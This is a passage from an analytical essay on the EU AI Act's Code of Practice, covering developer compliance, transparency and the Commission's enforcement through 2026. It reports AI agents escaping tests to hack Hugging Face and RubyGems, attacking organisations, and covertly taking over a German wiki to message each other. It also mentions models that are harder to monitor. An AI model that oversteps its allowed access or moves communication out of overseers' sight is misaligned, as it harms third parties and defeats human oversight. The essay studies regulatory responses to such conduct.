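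Ebers's objections to the content therefore still apply to much of the Code, but the legal argument has lost its main premise. Without an implementing act or a presumption of conformity, the Code does not change anyone's obligations under the Act. It also lacks the legal effects that were part of the reason for treating the standard in *James Elliott* as EU law. Gustavo Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) described approval by implementing act as optional and took a much more favourable view of the final text, though it too called the provision on external evaluators controversial. The complaint about procedure is also weaker for a voluntary text, and the member states' representatives on the Board did assess the finished Code.

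The best reply to Ebers is that developers can choose how to comply. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter called it "a way of complying", and signatories recognise in the chapter's recitals that other methods may achieve equal or better safety. The Act's recitals mention both internal and independent external testing. A developer that prefers internal testing can decline to sign the Code, or leave it, and defend its method to the AI Office.

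That reply works only if the AI Office accepts other methods in practice. The gap analysis already uses the Code as the point of comparison, and the European Commission's report on risk responsibilities even applies general principles of EU law, such as proportionality, to the Code's wording. If officials treat every difference from the Code as a deficiency, a developer that never signed could have to hire external evaluators. If the Commission fined it merely for not hiring them, the developer could defend itself with Ebers's argument, because the Commission would be enforcing a duty that the Parliament and the Council had not put in the Act.

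## What have AI developers changed since the Code was published?

Most of the leading Western AI developers have signed the whole Code. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

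The number of full signatories is a poor guide to support for the Code. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026 and 21 five months later, but no frontier developer left. The eight signatories that disappeared from the list, such as Lawise and Humane Technology, are not well-known model developers, and one company, AI Studio Delta, joined.

Meta refused to sign the Code on 18 July 2025, eight days after it was published. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Meta executive Joel Kaplan objected to "legal uncertainties" for developers and to measures that he said went far beyond the Act. The second complaint resembles Ebers's criticism of the Code's third draft.

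Meta did not sign the Code but has the same duties under the Act as the signatories, so it offers a rough comparison. If the signatories adopted a practice and Meta did not, the Code may be the cause. But Meta is one company and differs from the signatories in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove much.

### What developers already did

Much of the Code's safety chapter describes things that large developers did before the Code existed. In July 2025, OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it would sign if the member states' AI Board approved the text. It said that signing would reinforce measures it had introduced over several years. In 2023 it had published its Preparedness Framework, which explains how it tests models for serious risks before release, and it had updated the framework in April 2025. With each major release it published a system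 card, a report on what the model can do and which risks the company tested for. It also hired outside experts to try to make its models misbehave, and published results from its safety tests on a public website.

OpenAI had an incentive to say that it already followed the rules it was about to come under, but its claim is easy to check because most of these documents are public and dated. A July 2025 mapping by Stelling and others also matched existing company practices to the Code's safety measures.

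The companies also had some influence on the Code. OpenAI wrote that its safety work had informed the Code's development. As with the guidelines on distribution agreements, the Code can hardly have caused conduct that its drafters copied from the companies, so evidence of the Code's effect has to come from practices that began after July 2025.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, ten months after the Code appeared. The document explains how the company's safety and security practices match new legal requirements. OpenAI names two of these, the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how OpenAI manages serious risks, and the new document arranges the relevant parts of it around what regulators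 ask for.

California's law better explains why the document is public. Under the Code, signatories submit their frameworks to the AI Office but could otherwise keep them private. OpenAI would probably have published something similar even without the Code.

The framework covers the four kinds of risk that the Code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The Code is the most likely reason that the new framework includes manipulation. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Article 55 of the Act does not list particular risks. California's law is mainly concerned with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, and models that escape human control.

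This new risk category is the clearest sign of the Code's influence on a frontier developer's published policy, but the change is small. A company can add a risk to a governance document without changing how it tests for that risk. In its announcement, OpenAI gives no example of a model that it delayed, restricted or tested in a new way because of this category. It also says that its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, which suggests that it sees the new framework as a description of what it already does.

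On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it had strengthened its approach in line with the EU rules. Most of its examples were ones it had given a year earlier, and it introduced several as things it had done "for years". The statement doesn't mention copyright or OpenAI's training data, although the company signed the copyright chapter too.

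The most specific change in the statement relates to a different code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, which OpenAI has also endorsed. The company attaches metadata to images made with its tools and adds an invisible watermark that can survive if the metadata is removed. It was extending both methods to audio and working on other formats, including text, and it called this work consistent with its commitments under that code. This code is also voluntary but backed by binding law, since Article 50 of the Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. OpenAI therefore needed some marking method anyway, though the code may have influenced which ones it chose.

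Other developers have said less about what they changed. When enforcement began, Google said only that it was dedicated to meeting all applicable rules, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks predate the Code, so their existence is not evidence that signing it made a difference.

### Reporting serious incidents

Incident reports are a better test than policy documents, because filing one may harm the company. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. It defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches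 and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for the reports.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The company also notified the AI Office. Under the Act's definition alone, a lawyer could have argued that a break-in without lasting damage was not a serious incident. That argument is much harder to make under the Code, which treats cybersecurity breaches as a separate category. The notification therefore fits the Code's approach better than a narrow reading of the Act.

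OpenAI also had grounds for arguing that the Act did not apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. MLex (2026) explains that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance replies in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so the reporting duty applied. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) also consider the incident reportable in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warn that future ones may not be. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts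 have raised the same doubt about a similar incident, in which Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during tests.

So OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident when it might have had an excuse not to. The Next Web describes OpenAI's report on another incident, which the Commission confirmed in September, as the first filed since fines became possible. If that is right, OpenAI probably notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident before the Commission could have fined it for not reporting.

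However, OpenAI had little to gain from silence in this case, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its own and OpenAI had announced the incident publicly. Incidents that outsiders did not already know about are more informative, and OpenAI's record on those is worse.

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to each other, writing roughly 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks. Accounts differ on whether the company reported the incident to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* states that it did not. But The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying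 on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report. The Next Web also connects that report with the wiki. Regnier's statement is the stronger evidence, but he would not say when OpenAI had sent the report, so it is unclear whether the company met any deadline.

In the third case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report by 18 September. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, but if OpenAI's account is right, there was no breach to report.

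| Incident | Who made it public | Report to the AI Office | Fit with the Code's categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, after Hugging Face had detected it | Yes | Clear: a cybersecurity breach |
| German wiki | Outside researchers | Yes, according to the Commission, but the date is unknown | Unclear: no measurable harm |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers | None by 18 September 2026 | Disputed: depends on what the agents did |

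The pattern is consistent with the older record in competition law, where guidance worked best when companies could apply it without guessing. The Code is clear about break-ins but, as The Next Web points out, has no obvious deadline for a model that does something nobody intended but causes no concrete damage. Three incidents at one company are too few to establish that the same holds for the Code, though, and publicity explains the pattern about as well as the Code does.

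Publicity also better explains what OpenAI did next. In mid-September 2026, it announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster and disclosed several more cases of models taking unexpected actions. The Code's deadlines had been public for more than a year by then, but researchers and journalists had recently exposed two incidents within a few weeks.

### The training-data summary

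The training-data summary is a binding duty with a compulsory template, so it shows how developers treat a rule they cannot opt out of. Large developers were slow to comply. In an opinion piece, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025), Open Future looked for summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models, and found no meaningful summary for any of them. All three companies had signed the Code and had released these models after the duty began in August 2025. OpenAI and Google had included very short descriptions of their training data in the documents accompanying their models.

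By August 2026 the situation had improved. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries. The lab thought another 20 models should have had one, not counting models whose providers have until 2027. On these figures, about two thirds of the models had a summary. An earlier count in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 46 missing summaries. The two counts may not cover the same models, but the lab also observed that many more providers had published summaries by the time enforcement began.

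The timing suggests that the prospect of fines mattered. In the summer of 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine, while the duty and the template stayed the same. Companies may also have needed a year to collect the information, or waited for a new model before using the template.

A published summary can still be of little use. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for judging whether summaries serve their purpose, which is partly to help people exercise their rights over copyrighted works and personal data. The lab's website describes the problems as vague or incomplete information and summaries that are hard to find. It links to two reports by the news site Euractiv, one from March 2026 about researchers struggling to find the summaries and one from August about "half-hearted data disclosures".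 In Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, the researchers say open-source developers are doing better than the large companies.

The summaries are thin partly because of the template. Maynard, who compiles the published summaries into a dataset on a personal blog, points out that the template only requires developers to give the size of their training data in broad bands. A developer can choose the correct band and reveal very little. The researchers at the AI Accountability Lab also think the template has significant shortcomings. A thin summary may therefore show that a company did only what the template required.

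In 2026, when Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's flagship model, Maynard counted eleven models from seven providers with summaries on the official template. The providers included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Meta, which had refused to sign the Code. Anthropic and Mistral, which had signed all of it, still described their training data in ordinary prose, as did xAI. Any of these three may have switched to the template since.

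Signing the Code was therefore a poor predictor of whether a company used the compulsory template for the summary. This is evidence against the idea that signatories are simply the companies most willing to comply with the Act. It is not quite a failure of the Code, because the Code does not replace that template.

It is harder to tell whether developers have followed the voluntary Code more closely than the binding template, because anyone can check whether a summary exists, but the documents that signatories prepare under the Code go mainly to the AI Office and business customers. The summaries show that making the template binding was not enough to produce prompt compliance, even from companies with large legal departments. Slow or partial compliance with the voluntary Code would therefore not be unusually poor by comparison.

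### Are signatories more transparent?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators of what each had disclosed about its most important model. The indicators cover the model itself, how people use it, and how the company built it, including the data and computing power. Seven companies prepared reports on their own practices, and the researchers collected the information for the other six. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

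Companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher on average than those that had not. The difference came mostly from information about how people use the models, such as usage policies, and not from information about training data and computing power, which companies disclosed the least.

The study covers so few companies that leaving out a single one can change this result substantially, according to a rough calculation from its scores and group averages. If xAI counts as a signatory, the eight signatories averaged about 45 and the five other companies about 34. Without IBM, the signatories' average falls to about 38 and most of the gap disappears. If one instead leaves out AI21 Labs, which did not sign but scored 66, the others' average falls to 26 and the gap grows to 19 points.

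The index also came too early to measure the effect of signing. Scoring ended before October 2025, less than three months after the Code appeared, so any difference at that point mainly reflects how open the companies already were when they signed.

Changes over time are more relevant, but they do not clearly favour the signatories either. The table shows each company's change in the index and Maynard's count of training-data summaries.

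| Company | Code | Change in index score, 2024 to 2025 | Summary on the official template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Whole | −2 | None found |
| Anthropic | Whole | −5 | None found |
| Google | Whole | −6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Whole | −14 | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Whole | −37 | None found |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Not scored in 2024 | None found |
| Meta | Not signed | −29 | Yes |

Every company with two scores in the table became less transparent by this measure, and a signatory's score fell the most. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators in 2025, so some of the decline may come from harder questions. However, they found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to provide. A later edition of the index would be a much better test, because companies would have had time to act on the Code. It would still not cover documents that signatories give only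 to the AI Office or to customers.

A much larger study, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), looked at smaller developers by searching Hugging Face for references to the Act. It covered everything public on the platform up to early September 2026, including more than 4.2 million "cards", the pages on which developers describe a model, dataset or application. Two people read the matches and sorted them into categories, agreeing on 96 percent before they discussed the rest. After the researchers removed irrelevant matches and texts in other languages, 1,394 cards remained, or about one in 3,000 of all the cards searched.

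Most of those cards (1,129) contained a statement about compliance or who was responsible for it. Often the owner claimed to comply, or told users that they were responsible for compliance, in a sentence or two. Few statements explained how the model met the requirements.

The study mainly shows that people do not routinely mention the Act when they document AI models. The researchers contrast this with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, for which compliance statements are common. The low figure does not mean that almost nobody complies with the Act. Most of the models on Hugging Face are probably not general-purpose models in the Act's sense, or are small modifications of someone else's model, so their owners have no duties as providers. The researchers also searched for the Act's name and number, so they would have missed a card that mentioned only the Code. Frontier developers keep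 most of their leading models off the platform.

The owner of one card argued that the model was not a general-purpose model because its training used less than 10^23 operations, which the owner called the Act's threshold. The number is actually an indicative criterion from the Commission's Guidelines, so the owner treated nonbinding guidance as law and applied it more strictly than the Commission intended. This is only one case, and the researchers found only nine cards claiming that the Act or part of it did not apply. But it is what we would expect if the Guidelines influence developers mainly by leading some of them to conclude that they don't have to do anything.

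The owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they retired the models partly to prepare for the Act's requirements. This changed what the company offers, but the owners cited the binding Act as a reason.

### Other explanations for what developers do

Companies chose whether to sign, and some may have signed because it required little of them. xAI fits this explanation well, since it declined the transparency chapter and shared the lowest score in the transparency index. IBM, which had the highest score, signed the whole Code. Mistral fits less well, since it also signed the whole Code but was in the index's bottom group, which averaged 15. It may have expected to improve or thought that the AI Office would not ask for much.

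Customers are another likely influence. The three most transparent companies in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and AI21 Labs did not sign the Code. In this small group of companies, the type of customer predicts transparency better than signing the Code does. A bank buying a model needs to know how it was made, while people using a free chatbot rarely ask.

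Public authorities may add to this pressure. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to help German public bodies choose language models. They work for Bundesdruckerei, which prints Germany's passports and banknotes. They tested 39 models on German-language tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions, and also assessed energy use, political values, the tendency to make things up, and how open each provider is. They cite Article 53 as one reason documented compliance matters more to public buyers than before. A developer that wants German government contracts therefore has a commercial reason to document its models, whether or not it has signed the Code.

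For now this pressure is probably weak. In the experience of Dalerci and colleagues, German authorities seldom choose models based on systematic tests, and media coverage of a new release or a model's country of origin influences them more often. If public buyers required the Code's documentation form in their tenders, the Code could affect developers through their sales as well as through the AI Office.

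The transparency index also gives some idea of how companies respond to requests for openness that they are legally free to refuse. In 2024, 14 companies submitted reports when asked. On average, they published new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58. In 2025 the average fell to about 41, on a revised set of indicators. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the best performers, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it no longer did so in 2025.

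Voluntary openness can therefore spread and fade quickly. The comparison with the Code is imperfect, because these companies had not formally promised to keep publishing. AI21 Labs could stop publishing its energy figures without having to explain why, but a signatory that abandoned its safety framework would still have to satisfy Article 55 of the Act, and the AI Office could ask how it planned to do so.

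## How has the Commission enforced the AI rules since August 2026?

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had formally asked dozens of AI developers for information. It had not announced any model evaluations, orders to change or withdraw a model, or fines. So far, the evidence on whether it treats signatories of the Code better comes from which developers it questioned and what it asked them.

### The powers that began on 2 August

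The Act gives the Commission several powers of increasing severity. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks them among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Commission does not have to use them in order and could, for example, fine a provider without first testing its model.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
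|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Dozens of companies from August, including OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint experts to do so, and demand access to it | None announced |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
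| Fine (Article 101) | Fine a provider for breaching the Act or for obstructing an investigation | None announced |

The AI Office can evaluate a model to resolve doubts about compliance that the provider's documents leave open, or to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and, unlike the AI Guidelines, is binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August.

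Under this regulation, the Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including the source code and the model's weights (its parameters). It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't track what the testers do.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could shrink the pool of experts whose independence is not in doubt, because the Code requires signatories with the most capable models to look for outside evaluators. However, the Commission can also appoint members of its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

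Before ordering measures under Article 93, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make these commitments binding and reopen the case if the provider breaks them. For instance, if a provider offered to follow one of the Code's measures, the Commission could make that measure binding on that provider, although it would remain voluntary for everyone else.

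In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. It can keep a model off the market as an interim measure if the model risks serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the provider appears to have broken the Act. This would delay a release much as the standstill obligation delays state aid, but the Commission has to justify each delay.

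A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose the fine. Each formal request for information restarts that period, though the total normally cannot exceed ten years. If a breach ended in September 2026 and the Commission formally requested information about it in October, it would have until October 2031 to impose a fine.

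### The first requests

According to Mätzler, the requests of 24 August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information", a term used in competition law. Under competition law, the Commission can fine a company for giving a false or misleading answer to a simple request, but not for leaving it unanswered. To compel a reply, it must adopt a formal decision.

The AI Act is stricter because, according to Stan, the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request. If a provider does not answer, the Commission can send a second request before imposing a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

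Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, described the requests in an interview with Euractiv. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent a separate set of requests, on copyright, to more than 30 companies.

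Virkkunen said that some providers had not received a request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. On copyright, it had written to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier gave a similar account in September. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

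The Commission did not name the recipients of the August requests. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

### Did signing the Code make a difference?

In the AI Guidelines, the Commission promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and warned that other providers might receive more requests. But neither Virkkunen nor Regnier mentioned signing the Code when they explained whom the Commission had chosen.

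One of the criteria they did mention, the training-data form, does not separate signatories of the Code from other developers. In Maynard's count of published summaries, Meta had used the official form without signing the Code, and the signatories Anthropic and Mistral had not used it. If that was still the case in August and the Commission applied its criterion consistently, it had a reason to write to Anthropic and Mistral that did not apply to Meta.

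In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the copyright chapter, so at least ten of the more than 30 companies it asked about copyright were not on the list. If the August list still had 28 names, as it did in April, the minimum falls to three. Neither figure is evidence that the Commission targeted non-signatories, because many AI companies have never signed.

Signing the Code may still have helped indirectly. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, and discuss the Code with it in the taskforce. The European Commission also says the AI Office has held technical talks with providers since 2025 about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. If a company has already explained its security in these talks, officials have less need to send a formal request.

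On Virkkunen's account, however, a company that cooperated without signing would get the same benefit. Separating the effect of signing from the effect of cooperating would require knowing how the Commission treated a non-signatory that cooperated fully or a signatory that did not, and the Commission has not published enough about the recipients to show this.

The questions are better evidence of the Code's influence. The Act does not require external testing, as Ebers pointed out, but the Commission asked developers how much access they give outside evaluators. Any recipient that had not signed the Code therefore had to explain its practice on a point that the Act leaves open but the Code covers in detail.

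This does not make external evaluation compulsory, because a developer could reply that it does all its testing itself and explain why that is enough. But its lawyers would know that "we follow the Code" is easier to defend, and they might advise the company to hire outside evaluators before the next request. The Code could therefore influence a company that refused to sign it.

Mätzler's account fits this explanation. He says the AI Office expects providers to have checked the criteria for general-purpose models and systemic risk, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied another way. The AI Guidelines contain the Commission's detailed criteria for general-purpose models, so a provider that has not read them is poorly prepared for the questions.

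### OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after their models attacked other organisations, even though both companies had signed the Code and were talking to the Commission. Reuters's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (31 July) describes the Commission as already discussing the incidents with them. After OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki, Regnier said that the Commission remained "in very close contact" with the company, according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*.

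On 11 September, Regnier issued a stronger warning when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Article 93 does give the Commission these powers, but Regnier did not announce that it would use them, and Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely. A recall would also work only for some models, because a developer can stop serving EU customers from its own computers but cannot retrieve a model that people have already downloaded.

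The warning also makes it harder to tell why OpenAI announced its framework for faster incident reports in mid-September, since the company may have feared losing access to the EU market.

The Commission then moved from talks to formal requests. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

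According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

These requests do not break the Commission's promise in the AI Guidelines, which offered signatories more trust but did not rule out questioning them. The Commission also held informal talks for about two months before making formal demands, which is fairly lenient after a cyberattack. But without a similar incident at a non-signatory, it is unclear whether the Commission would have moved faster against one.

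On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (The Next Web, *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports*, 2026).

Any case would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research, because both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risks during internal research. To support this, the Commission would probably cite the AI Guidelines' passages on a model's lifecycle and internal use. If OpenAI or Anthropic challenged a resulting fine, the EU courts would have to decide whether the Commission had read the Act correctly. The courts have reviewed competition guidelines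 in this way many times.

### Is the AI Office too small or too slow?

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Virkkunen had given a slightly higher number when Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She answered that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).

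Nair writes on the news site Forkast that the office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff, with applications due by 8 September. These hires would increase the office's total staff by more than a quarter, but the posts were for lawyers and operations staff as well as technical specialists.

The AI Office also gets help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and from a scientific panel. ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. Anthropic had earlier offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, so this testing appears to depend on the companies' cooperation and not on the Commission's power to demand access. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control and the difficulty of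 monitoring them.

People outside the AI Office can also report problems to it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These channels could matter a great deal, since outside researchers, not the AI Office, discovered what OpenAI's agents had done to the German wiki.

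The Commission has a practical reason to want signatures because its staff is small. Officials can check 21 companies against one Code much faster than they can judge 21 different methods. But having few staff also makes the Commission more dependent on what developers report about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the Future Society and other advocacy groups object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, among others. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

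Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His criticism is partly unfair, because the Commission had no power to compel answers when OpenAI disclosed the incident in July, and OpenAI also notified the AI Office. It applies better to the weeks after 2 August, when the Commission could have sent OpenAI a formal request but apparently preferred to keep talking.

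The Commission has said it is willing to go further. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying she is ready to take all the steps needed to make companies meet their obligations. Regnier said the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore".

The Commission has imposed no fine after four months, but this is only weak evidence that it is unwilling to. In the district heating pipe cartel case, the Commission took more than three years to move from inspections to fines. That pace would suit AI badly because developers replace their models so often. Whether the Commission demands access to a model when a provider's documents leave doubts will be a better sign of its intentions. It can do that within weeks and now has the procedure to do so.

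### New detail without new law

While it was questioning developers, the Commission also published more guidance on what the Code means. On 28 October 2026, it released its report on risk responsibilities under Commitment 8.

The commitment has three parts. Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the management works. The signatory must describe who holds these responsibilities in its safety framework. Measure 8.2 requires it to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture, which is much harder to check.

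Article 55 of the Act requires the company to assess and reduce the risks but does not specify who should check the assessment. Under Measure 8.1, managing a risk and providing assurance about how it is managed are different responsibilities. If the head of a research team decided that a new model was safe to release and also wrote the only review of that decision, the AI Office could therefore ask who reviews the team leader's work.

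The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. Failing an item on the report's checklist does not by itself breach even the Code. But signatories have agreed to take the AI Office's guidance into account, so if the Office adopted the checklist as its own guidance, a signatory that ignored it would have to explain why.

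The general principles of EU law that the report applies could lead to different conclusions. Proportionality might allow a small developer to give one person several of the responsibilities. *Effet utile*, the principle that rules should be interpreted so that they work in practice, supports a stricter reading if combining the responsibilities would leave nobody to check the work.

The Act does not mention these four responsibilities, so Commitment 8 could provide unusually clear evidence of whether soft law changes companies. If developers reorganise along these lines in 2027 and adopt the report's terms in their safety frameworks, the Code and the report will be the most likely explanation. But a company that only relabels existing jobs would produce much the same framework, so the evidence would also have to show who gained the power to delay or stop a release.

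Some of the Commission's guidance is even less formal. Discussing OpenAI's report on the German wiki, Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. Article 55 already requires companies to report possible corrective measures, so he added only the call for precision. His remark is not binding, but a lawyer drafting the next incident report would be unwise to ignore it, because the Commission will decide whether the report is good enough.
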